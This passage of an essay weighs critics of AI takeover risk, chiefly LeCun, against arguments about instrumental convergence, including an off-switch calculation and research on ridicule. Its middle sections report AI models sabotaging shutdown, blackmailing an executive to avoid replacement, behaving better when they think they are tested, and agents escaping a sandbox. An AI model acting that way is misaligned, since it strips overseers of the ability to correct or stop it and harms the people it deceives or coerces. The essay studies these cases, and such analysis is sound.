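| Programs that label photographs cannot answer questions about Frisbees (2017) | True then, but newer systems can |
| No program understands a page of code as well as a student after one month's teaching (2017) | True then, but AI now does much of the coding at AI companies |
| Each new subject needs its own specially built learning system (2017) | True then, but one language model now covers many subjects |
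| Self-driving cars may need four to six decades from 1987 for real deployment (2017) | Plausible: taxis without drivers run in several American cities, with remote human help |
| With great luck, AI will have a lizard's intentionality within thirty years (2014) | Hard to mark, since nobody has agreed on a test |

Brooks described the machines of 2017 accurately, but anyone who used his description to predict the next ten years of software would have been badly wrong. He did better on hardware. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review published in the summer of 2026, he settled seven more of his forecasts early. One was that driverless taxis would not reach fifty large American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in a single year to prove him wrong.

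Many of his predictions say only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. These fail only if the technology arrives too soon, which favours a pessimist. He also sometimes marks his own predictions generously. He had predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea what it would be. But language models are a form of deep learning, as his own account of how they work makes clear.

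In an August post, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) blamed bad forecasts on people who confuse the different speeds at which technologies develop and spread. He wrote that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach really solid laboratory demonstrations. By his own dates, language models took only six years to go from their key paper in 2017 to general acceptance as the next big thing in 2023. He could reply that the underlying ideas about neural networks are much older, but forecasters would then have to know which old idea is about to mature.

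His rule fits robots better. In November 2026, Robohub reported that AI100, a long-running study of the field based at Stanford, had listed AI with a physical body among its most inspiring open challenges. Slow progress in robotics makes it harder to believe that a machine could quickly take over the physical world, but it offers less protection against software that acts over the internet, which is how the agents of 2026 reached other organisations.

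In one of his newer predictions, in the January scorecard, Brooks wrote that language models cannot go straight from training into the world, and that developers will have to surround them with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in". He added that nobody had yet invented those mechanisms for most uses. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment six months later.

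## Yann LeCun on machines that want to take over

Brooks expected developers to surround a language model with mechanisms that constrain it. Yann LeCun would instead include the constraints among the machine's own goals. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could destroy humanity, and LeCun thinks they are wrong.

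### The dismissals, in order

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Scientific American's blog network published the essay on 26 September 2019, and a long argument on Facebook followed.

In June 2023 LeCun told the BBC that the idea of an existential threat from AI was "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* quotes him in the same interview calling takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". On 22 June, at the Munk Debate in Toronto, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate*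 (2023) records a swing of 3 per cent against the motion, so LeCun's side won, though persuading an audience is not evidence about AI.

In October 2024, LeCun told the Wall Street Journal that the danger was "complete B.S.", in an interview that Mind Matters quotes. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* describes his reply that May to a departing OpenAI researcher who had called for work on controlling AI much smarter than people. LeCun first wanted to see "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat.

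| When and where | Remark | Premise it would weaken if true |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019, Facebook | Without a design for such a machine, people are arguing about "the sex of angels" | None: it is about how far off the danger is |
| June 2023, BBC | The threat is "preposterously ridiculous" | None |
| June 2023, BBC | People project human nature onto machines | None directly: it is about why people believe the stories |
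| January 2024, TIME | Nobody will turn on a gigantic computer that takes over the world a minute later | Fast self-improvement, and the lack of warning |
| May 2024, X | Researchers cannot yet design anything smarter than a house cat | None: it is about how far off the danger is |
| October 2024, Wall Street Journal | The danger is "complete B.S." | None |

The remarks about angels and cats, made five years apart, are the same joke, and both mention a "hint" of a design. Both also contain a claim about timing. MIRI's answer to Brooks applies to that claim, because a distant danger may still need early work.

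### Horns, elephants and orangutans

In Scientific American, LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. The goal itself comes from elsewhere, and in animals it came from evolution. Among our often violent primate ancestors, a clever individual could rise in the group, so people came to associate intelligence with dominance. But LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. An AI has not gone through natural selection, so it has no survival instinct unless somebody builds one.

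LeCun and Zador drew their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while males associate more loosely and often fight, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

Pinker had made much the same point about motives a year earlier. The elephant example is a good reply to anyone who thinks a clever machine will want power because clever creatures do, but neither it nor Pinker's point addresses instrumental convergence, the argument that a machine with almost any goal could seek power as a means to it.

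When Billy Perrigo pressed him about humans in an interview for TIME, LeCun said that the smartest people do not want to dominate others. Perrigo replied that the people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun answered that many very clever people, himself included, have no desire to be anyone's boss. He added that orangutans have no urge to dominate because it would be useless to them. Perrigo responded that this is why humans, not orangutans, are the dominant species.

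Orangutans make a better example for the other side. They are critically endangered largely because people have cleared their forests for timber and palm oil, not because anyone wanted to dominate them.

The claim that AI has escaped evolution also needs a qualification that mattered less in 2019. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by people, who have a survival instinct because of natural selection. Those people have also written many stories about machines that fight to stay switched on. A model can imitate what such a person or machine would do without having any instinct of its own.

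LeCun does accept that a machine with a badly chosen goal can kill people. In *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he discussed HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills crew members because they might interfere with the mission. He called it an example of value misalignment, and said that a machine with an objective and no constraints will do stupid or damaging things to achieve it. He disagrees with the defenders about whether anyone would leave the constraints out.

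### The quarrel on Facebook

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the argument that followed the essay. A reader, Elliot Olds, began it by saying that LeCun had never answered the main point. Olds argued that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because it couldn't make money while switched off.

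Stuart Russell then described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Another agent, a "human", has some chance of switching the robot off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. However small that chance is, the best solution always includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that nobody had given this robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

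LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world, where people are smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them moronic objectives. He listed five defences:

1. The robot loses its reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee.
2. Designers would include safeguard terms in the objective.
3. They would be able to add more terms later.
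4. Even a superintelligent machine obeys physics, and something as simple as a virus can kill a far more intelligent being.
5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

Zador questioned whether switching off the human was the best solution. He argued that a robot that is not omnipotent would risk retaliation, and that an omnipotent one could protect its switch in countless other ways, such as with a force field. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

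The exchange was bad-tempered in places. Russell compared Zador's objection to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid in Vanity Fair. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) reported the exchange as a debate about whether AI will murder everyone.

### The coffee robot in numbers

Zador's objection fits into Russell's problem if disabling the switch costs something. Let the coffee be worth 1 to the robot, let *p* be the chance that someone switches it off before it delivers, and let *c* be the cost of disabling the switch, including the effort and the risk of retaliation. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect 1 − *p*. If it disables the switch, it gets 1 − *c*. So it disables the switch whenever

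*p* > *c*

In Russell's version, the cost *c* is 0, so any chance of interference is enough. With a 5 per cent chance of being switched off, the choice looks like this.

| Cost of disabling the switch | Expected score if it leaves the switch | Score if it disables the switch | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | Disables it |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.98 | Disables it |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Leaves it |

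Suppose the designers add LeCun's safeguard term, which subtracts 1 from the score whenever the robot disobeys by disabling its switch. Disabling the switch can now earn at most 0, while leaving it alone earns 0.95, so the robot leaves it alone. LeCun asked, "Why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" In this example, he is right that the safeguard is easy to add.

His first defence also works here, because a robot that has delivered its only coffee gains nothing by staying on. But few people would want a robot that delivers only one coffee. Suppose the robot brings a coffee every morning for a year, and each morning there is a 1 per cent chance that someone switches it off for good before it delivers. If it leaves the switch alone, it will deliver about 96 coffees on average. If it disables the switch, it will deliver 365 and lose 1 point to the penalty, for a score of 364. The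 designers would need a penalty of about 270 to stop it. The penalty has to exceed everything the machine could gain by disabling the switch, and that gain may be very large for a machine that runs for decades.

The robot may also find a way around the switch that the penalty does not cover. For example, it might lure the person to the far end of the building with a false phone call, which lowers its score by 0.01. It would then score 0.99 for a single coffee, which is better than 0.95, without touching the switch. The designers can add a term about phone calls, but then they have to think of the next trick. If there are twenty such tricks and the designers have a 95 per cent chance of foreseeing each one, independently of the others, they have only a 36 per cent chance of foreseeing all twenty.

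In the thread, Richard Mallah said there are too many caveats to add each one to the objective. Russell went further, saying there was no hope of working out the right values in advance and putting them into the machine. He wanted designers to make the machine uncertain about its objective. Suppose a robot's plan has, by its own estimate, a 90 per cent chance of being worth 1 to people and a 10 per cent chance of doing harm worth −20. If the robot disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. If it leaves the switch to a person who will stop it in the harmful case, the expected value is 0.9, so it has a reason to keep the switch working. This holds only if the person knows better than the robot and the robot believes that.

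Russell's calculation provides a counterexample that refutes the claim that a machine has no reason to preserve itself unless someone gives it an instinct to do so. It doesn't show that real machines will resist being switched off, because they may not maximise anything, and resisting may have serious drawbacks. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, complained that nobody in the thread realised they should be debating how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given the real world and the objectives a machine is likely to have.

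Whether a machine would avoid being switched off depends a great deal on where its goals come from. Suppose it can bring about any of three outcomes if it stays on, and switching it off always leads to a fourth. If its goal ranks the four at random, each is equally likely to come first, so staying on is best for three goals out of four. If staying on makes 99 outcomes possible instead of three, it is best for 99 goals out of 100. But developers do not pick goals at random, and they can train a machine to rank shutdown highly when people ask for it.

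### Correcting the objective later

LeCun thought he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be easy to update, and people must update them when bad effects appear. He pointed out that societies have done this for thousands of years by raising children and passing laws. He argued that it should be much easier with machines, because people can change a machine's objective directly, whereas a law only gives a person reasons to behave.

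The question of foresight therefore depends on correction, the last of the six premises. LeCun's position is stronger here, since companies retrain their models all the time and a model that has misbehaved in testing can't refuse. But an update can stop the coffee robot from getting the coffee, just as the off switch can. Unless its objective already makes it accept updates, a capable enough robot has the same reason to avoid both, so designers have to get that part of the objective right the first time.

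Present models are also harder to edit than LeCun suggests. Developers choose what to reward during training, but the result is a network of many billions of numbers, and the goal isn't written anywhere in it. They can retrain the network and see whether it behaves better. LeCun was thinking of a different kind of machine, with an explicit objective that people can read and change.

LeCun's fifth defence was a machine that hunts other machines, and it became a slogan. He told TIME that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", much as society has police and armies. TIME's Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which good AI would not have if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun replied that anyone in America can buy a gun. When Perrigo asked, "And that's going well?", LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI.

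The claim that specialised machines always beat general ones has held up poorly, since general language models have replaced many programs built for a single language task. LeCun has a fair point that attackers are not the only ones who will have AI, and he told The Hub (2023) that social media companies already rely on it to remove terrorist propaganda. But defenders also have to notice an attack and work out who is behind it, so having AI does not guarantee that they will win.

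Bengio tried to sum up the disagreement by suggesting that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of solving the problem of misaligned values, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everybody means eight million expected deaths, so two people could agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to worry. But LeCun never said where such a figure would come from. He also insisted that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such", and Russell answered with the example of climate change, which nobody designed.

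### Models that resist being switched off

In 2019 LeCun could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their tasks without reference to any objective. By 2025 some language models could use a computer for long stretches, and researchers could see what they did when somebody was about to turn them off.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models simple maths problems and told them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. With so few runs, the true rate for that second case could easily be anywhere from 3 to 14 per cent. In a larger study later in 2025, which included newer models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, Palisade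 reported sabotage in up to 97 per cent of runs under some conditions.

The instruction to allow the shutdown corresponds to LeCun's safeguard term, and it helped a great deal but did not always work. LeCun could fairly object that it was only a sentence in a prompt, which a language model might not follow, while he wants a term that the machine cannot ignore.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, suggested a more mundane explanation. The models were told both to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down, and it may have been unclear which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade also tried clearer wording, which reduced the sabotage but did not end it in every model.

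In a study of what it called agentic misalignment, published in June 2025, Anthropic gave models a stronger motive. It put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at invented firms. In one scenario the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Telling the models not to do such things lowered the rates, to 37 per cent for Claude Opus 4, but did not bring them to zero.

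Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use, and that it had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. It also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. Models may behave better when they think someone is watching, which would make them look safer in tests than they are. But a model's stated belief is not a reliable guide to what caused its behaviour.

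### Lessons from a chimp

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute thought researchers were reading too much into results of this kind. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compared research on scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. In one of those attempts, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", which some people took for a new compound word. She may just have been naming the water and the bird. Herbert Terrace had raised hopes for another chimpanzee, Nim, but he later studied the films and found that Nim was largely copying his teachers.

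Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in research on AI scheming. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked proper control conditions, had no clear theory of what scheming is, and described models with words such as "wants" and "pretends", which assume what the studies were supposed to test. Summerfield and colleagues asked for better experiments and did not claim that the danger was imaginary.

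Their criticism is a good reason not to describe o3 as afraid to die. The rates changed enormously with a sentence or two of instructions, which should not happen if a model has a firm goal of survival. Claude Sonnet 4's changing answers about being disconnected, in the study by Hägele and colleagues, also suggest that it lacks such a goal. A model trained on many stories about computers like HAL may also be continuing a familiar plot.

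However, instrumental convergence does not require a machine to fear death. A model that sabotages a shutdown because it would stop the model from finishing its task is behaving like the coffee robot. Palisade's control condition matters more here than any transcript. Nobody asked o3 to survive, yet it interfered in most runs unless it was told not to. This is fair evidence against LeCun's claim that people would have to build in a drive for such behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that the behaviour would persist if developers tried to remove it, which LeCun also denies.

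### Why LeCun expects language models to disappear

LeCun has another reason not to worry about these results. He told TIME that language models are useful but "not a path towards human-level intelligence". He said they do not understand the physical world, cannot really reason, and can plan only things they have been trained on.

He supported this with a calculation. A large model learns from about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, at roughly two bytes each, which makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person would need 170,000 years to read it. A four-year-old child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second:

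20,000,000 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

By this count, the child has taken in at least fifty times as much data as the model, none of it from reading. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from experience of the world and isn't in any text.

The arithmetic is correct, but a byte of video doesn't necessarily teach as much as a byte of text. A child who looks at a wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes and learns almost nothing from them. Children born blind never get most of those 10¹⁵ bytes, yet they grow up with common sense. The calculation makes it plausible that models trained on text miss something important about the physical world, and slow progress in robotics is consistent with this. But it doesn't establish any limits on what those models can do in mathematics or software.

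LeCun's claims about what AI systems can do have held up badly. In the same interview, he said that the systems of the time "can't invent new things" and roughly repeat what they have read. According to Zvi's newsletter *AI #196* (26 November 2026), Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have since proved the Riemann hypothesis in a form that software can verify, and Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If that is right, Claude has helped to produce a proof that no earlier text contained.

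In 2023 LeCun bet that autoregressive language models, which produce text one piece at a time, would disappear within five years and be replaced by something easier to control. His deadline is June 2028. As of late 2026, the most capable AI systems still descend from those models.

In that interview with The Hub, he also called such models "intrinsically unsafe". He said that anyone who believes they will reach human level just by being made larger should expect them to be unsafe at that level too. He did not believe they would, so much of his confidence about safety rests on that forecast. If it is wrong, and companies reach human-level AI with language models, then by his own account that AI can't be made safe.

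### A solution nobody had built

LeCun's alternative is a machine that predicts the results of possible actions and picks the one that best satisfies its objectives, which include guardrails. In a long 2022 paper, he divided the objectives into a fixed part that the machine cannot alter and a part that people can train. He had already proposed the trainable part in the Facebook thread. In a lecture at Columbia in October 2024, he promised AI that can reason and plan yet is "steerable and safe", according to *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024).

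LeCun told The Hub that he had a potential solution "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." A minute later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

Parts of it exist now. In 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model that learned to predict what happens next from more than a million hours of video. After training on a further 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan the movements of a robot arm in laboratories it had never seen. Given a picture of the desired result, it looks for the movements whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture. Meta reported that the arm successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. So a machine can plan in the way LeCun described, at least with cups and boxes, but the experiment did not test whether a guardrail would hold when breaking it was the best way to achieve the objective.

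LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and discussed his departure and the limits of language models with Heikkilä in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which develops his approach, and still teaches at New York University. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with Manyika (LeCun and Manyika 2026), he recalled his pride in driver-assistance systems that use neural networks. They are now compulsory in Europe, and he credits them with reducing frontal collisions by 40 per cent. That is a good record, but it comes from systems that do not try to get around their own safety controls.

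LeCun had told The Hub that developers would keep early systems in a "sandbox", where they could switch them off. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of their sandbox, and it is hard to find any public comment by LeCun about it. Bengio called the agents' data breach "deeply concerning" and a wake-up call, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*.

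Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, answered Bengio with an argument close to LeCun's. She said that software has no purposes apart from the specifications, incentives and tests its developers choose. In her view, when it deceives people or tries to preserve itself, that is evidence of poor safeguards, not of "an emergent will by the software". She went further than LeCun, arguing that governments should hold companies liable for foreseeable harm and require testing before release. Her account rightly blames developers, but it also describes them leaving out safeguards, which LeCun had said nobody would be stupid enough to do.

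## What the five critics share and where they contradict each other

LeCun and Cegłowski both reject the takeover story, but their views of engineers can hardly both be right. LeCun thought nobody would be stupid enough to leave the safeguards out of a powerful machine, while Cegłowski thought people could not build anything right, even a webcam. The table compares all five critics on the six premises and shows other conflicts like this one. "Doubts" means that a critic gives reasons against a premise without rejecting it, and "ignores" means that he says little or nothing about it.

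| Critic | 1. Orthogonality | 2. Goal misspecification | 3. Instrumental convergence | 4. Fast self-improvement | 5. Overpowering intelligence | 6. No warning or correction | Version he mocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cegłowski | Denies | Accepts in effect | Denies | Denies | Denies | Accepts in part | A paperclip computer that "becomes sentient" |
| Chiang | Denies | Ignores | Doubts | Denies | Doubts | Ignores | Elon Musk's strawberry picker |
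| Pinker | Accepts | Denies | Ignores | Denies | Denies | Denies | A genie that takes orders literally, and a machine bent on conquest |
| Brooks | Denies for very capable machines | Accepts on a small scale | Ignores | Denies | Doubts | Denies | A malevolent AI, and later a paperclip program that outwits society |
| LeCun | Accepts | Denies | Accepts in theory, denies in practice | Denies | Doubts | Denies | A machine with an urge to dominate |

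Some of these entries are judgement calls. Chiang's 2017 essay hardly touches instrumental convergence, for example, but the trade publication NAB Amplify reported in 2023 that he was not convinced AI would develop goals of its own and stop people from switching it off. Cegłowski's pessimism about software implies that he accepts goal misspecification, though he never says so.

Only the fourth column has the same answer all the way down.

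The last column matters because every version in it adds something easy to mock. In his Zagreb talk, *Superintelligence*, Cegłowski describes a computer that runs a paperclip factory, "becomes sentient" and improves itself to godlike powers. He also uses the word "sentient" when he retells Bostrom's scenario about nerve gas. Bostrom had left open whether such a machine would have any inner life. A listener who doubts that computers can be conscious will therefore mistake a flaw in Cegłowski's summary for a flaw in Bostrom's argument.

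Brooks added malice to Bostrom's story, LeCun added an urge to dominate, and Pinker made the machine all-knowing. Chiang had a better excuse for departing from Bostrom's version, since he was answering a different story that Musk had told.

These additions were already in the newspapers, so the critics did not invent them. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) retells an incident from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. At a World Economic Forum meeting, Russell guessed that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime, and stressed that this was off the record. Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph had published his remarks with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots. Anyone who met the idea in that form had good reason to laugh at it, but ridiculing the robots does not answer Russell's argument.

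### Goals, engineers and projection

Pinker and LeCun argue that intelligence doesn't come with any particular goals. But Cegłowski and Chiang argue that a clever mind would have complicated goals, or would reconsider a simple one. Brooks comes close to this view when he says that a program able to outwit society would understand the trouble it was causing.

If Pinker and LeCun are right, Chiang's machine has no reason to give up its strawberry fields unless somebody gave it a goal that conflicts with them. Chiang's hope depends on a machine that can step back, question the goal its designers chose and drop it. If he is right, such a machine could presumably question its guardrails too, which is a problem for LeCun because his plan depends on the machine keeping the objectives its designers chose.

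This affects how much reassurance a reader can draw from the two sides together. Imagine a woman who thinks Chiang has an 80 per cent chance of being right that a clever machine would give up a destructive goal. She also thinks engineers have an 80 per cent chance of giving it a good goal in the first place, as Pinker expects. If these were separate safety nets, both would fail only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. But Pinker's net is of use only if goals come from the engineers. Suppose she is 70 per cent sure that they do. Then she can give Chiang's view at most 30 per cent, and the chance of trouble is

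0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

or 14 per cent, more than three times as much. The figures are invented, and the critics' objections do still lower the risk between them. They just lower it by less than a reader would think who had nodded along to each in turn.

The critics disagree almost as sharply about how far to trust engineers. Pinker and LeCun trust them to test their machines and add safeguards. Cegłowski points to code that still had crippling errors after experts had audited it and people had used it for years. Even Brooks, who is optimistic about correction, doubts that anyone can prove a program safe from hackers.

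Both sides have real examples. Aeroplanes are very safe and webcams are not, probably because a crash brings investigators and lawsuits while a hacked webcam usually brings neither. So it matters a great deal whether AI companies come to resemble aircraft makers or webcam makers, and none of the five critics spends much time on that.

They also disagree about why anyone believes the stories. Four of them say that believers project themselves onto the imagined machine. Cegłowski and Chiang see ambitious technologists in it, while Pinker and LeCun see an ape fighting for rank. These explanations could all be partly true of different people. But it's suspicious that one belief resembles so many things so well, and Scott Alexander's black hole example in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* shows how easy such resemblances are to find.

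### Doubts that recur

The critics agree most in rejecting a sudden takeover, but they argue from different evidence. Cegłowski started from how long minds take to learn, Chiang from the history of inventions, Pinker from chip factories, and Brooks from factory wiring and iPods. LeCun thought it absurd that somebody would turn on a gigantic computer and lose control of the world a minute later. Their agreement carries more weight because they didn't copy one another, though Cegłowski and Chiang make nearly the same point about civilisation, and Pinker borrowed his factory example from Ramez Naam. Their objections to suddenness don't rule out a slower version of the paperclip story.

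All five also doubt that intelligence is a single power that a machine could have more of. Cegłowski was suspicious of people who treat it "like CPU speed", as if any smart enough being could imitate a less intelligent one, however differently their minds worked. Chiang called superintelligence poorly defined, and Pinker described intelligence as a collection of gadgets. Brooks warned against inferring general competence from one performance, and LeCun expected specialised machines to beat general ones.

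Doubt about whether intelligence can be defined also weakens some of the critics' own claims. Cegłowski said nobody can define intelligence, and a few minutes later suggested that complex motivations may be part of it. If the word is too vague to support predictions of disaster, it can't support his prediction that a paperclip maximizer would write poems about paperclips either.

Another complaint is that the worriers reason far ahead of their evidence. Cegłowski and Brooks both illustrate it with Isaac Newton and an object from the future. Brooks imagines giving him an iPhone, while Cegłowski imagines sending a modern chemistry textbook back to Newton and the alchemist George Starkey. Cegłowski thinks the study of the mind today is about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. The alchemists were careful experimenters and were right that matter consists of tiny particles. But they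 could not weigh gases precisely enough to discover that the products of a reaction weigh as much as the ingredients, and mercury, which fascinated them because it is a liquid metal, led them astray.

In Cegłowski's story, the alchemists search the textbook for the Philosopher's Stone, which turns base metal into gold, and they find it. But the gold is radioactive, so nobody wants it. People instead use the discovery to make a new metal, two handfuls of which can blow up a city.

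The comparison with alchemy is an excellent argument for modesty. Newton could not have predicted how transmutation would be achieved or what it would lead to, and people who write about superintelligence may be just as confused. But the comparison gives little reason for calm, because the alchemists were wrong about the method, the timing and the purpose, and transmutation still turned out to be possible and far more dangerous than they had imagined.

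### What ridicule does to an audience

Cegłowski said he was trying to vaccinate his listeners, a psychological claim that researchers can test, at least roughly. In 2007 Robin Nabi and colleagues proposed that jokes have two opposing effects on persuasion. People argue back less when they are laughing, which should make a message more persuasive, but they also dismiss it as just a joke, which should make it less so. The researchers reported a "sleeper effect", in which the message gained influence later, as if people had forgotten that it was delivered in a joke.

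A much larger body of evidence gives only partial support. *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) combined 89 studies of humour and persuasion and found a small immediate effect but no sleeper effect. The correlation between humour and persuasion was 0.13 overall, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.23 for what people learned, 0.12 for their attitudes and 0.09 for what they intended to do.

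Suppose equal numbers of people hear a message with and without jokes, and half of all of them change their minds. A correlation of 0.12 would mean that the message persuades about 56 in 100 of those who hear the jokes and 44 in 100 of those who don't. That gap could decide a debate in a hall, but the jokes wouldn't change most people's minds.

Moderately funny messages also persuaded more than dull or extremely funny ones, and humour tied to the subject worked better on people who already cared about it. Cegłowski's desert island should therefore be more persuasive than his line about Batman to programmers who follow AI, because the island contains the argument. Humour's larger effect on learning may help explain why Boing Boing could still repeat the line about Hawking's cat ten years after the talk.

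Most of these studies concern humour in general, and ridicule of believers is a special case. Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, recruited 813 Hungarians online, of whom 709 listened to every recording to the end. First everyone heard a four-and-a-half-minute speech claiming that bankers, Jews and the European Union were secretly controlling or exploiting Hungary. They rated their agreement with eight statements on a scale from 0 to 10. Then each person heard one of four recordings:

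- a point-by-point rebuttal with figures
- a speech that made fun of people who believe such things, including those who believe in lizard men
- an appeal to sympathise with the people the theory accuses
- a weather forecast, as a control

Afterwards they rated the statements again. The rebuttal and the ridicule both reduced belief, but the appeal to sympathy had no effect. People were also more likely to change their minds if the speaker seemed intelligent and competent, as Harvard professors and Turing Award winners usually do.

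The ridiculing speech went through the same logical flaws as the rebuttal, so the experiment didn't test ridicule alone. Listeners also gave their second ratings straight after the recording, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. Orosz and colleagues think ridicule works because listeners don't want to be laughed at and so distance themselves from the believers. That process doesn't depend on the belief being false, so a speaker could presumably use ridicule to turn people away from a true belief too, though the experiment didn't test this.

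People who already hold a belief may react differently. *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, a study of former conspiracy theorists, suggests that mockery is ineffective and may make believers defensive, while calm argument without personal attacks seems less threatening. Its evidence is former believers' recollections of why they left. This may still fit with the Hungarian result, because ridicule could work as the word "vaccinate" implies, discouraging people who have only just heard of an idea, but harden those who have built their lives around it.

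Ridicule can also hurt its target. The Psychologist describes a study in which 1,311 people watched either a satirical television sketch about a public figure or a video that criticised him directly. The two groups found what they watched equally critical, but those who saw the sketch rated his reputation slightly lower. Derek Rucker, a marketing professor, warns in Kellogg Insight's *Does satire soften the blow of criticism* that poking fun at people may make them seem less than human.

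None of these experiments was about AI, and in many experiments on humour it's hard to tell how much effect the joke itself had. Miczo and Zhao, in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, reviewed 47 articles and found that most compared one funny item with one unfunny item. Other differences between the two items may also have affected the results.

### The defenders' own jokes

The worriers also use ridicule. In his reply to Chiang, after bringing up black holes, Alexander joked that Stephen Hawking, who was paralysed but communicated through a machine, had naturally discovered that information can escape from something inert. He then said Chiang thought the worriers were peddling science fiction because Chiang writes it himself.

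Some readers reacted to Alexander's parody as a sceptical reader might react to Cegłowski. One wrote that the post convinced him no more than if Alexander had asked people to trust him. He objected to restating an opponent's view as something silly and then attacking the silly version, because anyone can do that to a true claim as well. Another answered that Alexander was examining the logic of an argument and needed no evidence about AI. Both were right, since a parody can show that an argument fails without showing that its conclusion is false.

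The Los Alamos physicists in Cegłowski's talk did better than either side. They calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, though they could easily have laughed at the idea.

### Whether dismissal comes from ignorance

Defenders often suspect that critics mock the arguments because they have never encountered them. Severin Field tried to test this with a survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who answered, about two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked on AI safety.

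The survey's respondents rated how well they knew various ideas. 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. The survey's abstract misreports the second figure as the share who "had heard of" the idea. Only a third were equally unfamiliar with the AI alignment problem, and nobody was unfamiliar with machine-learning algorithms.

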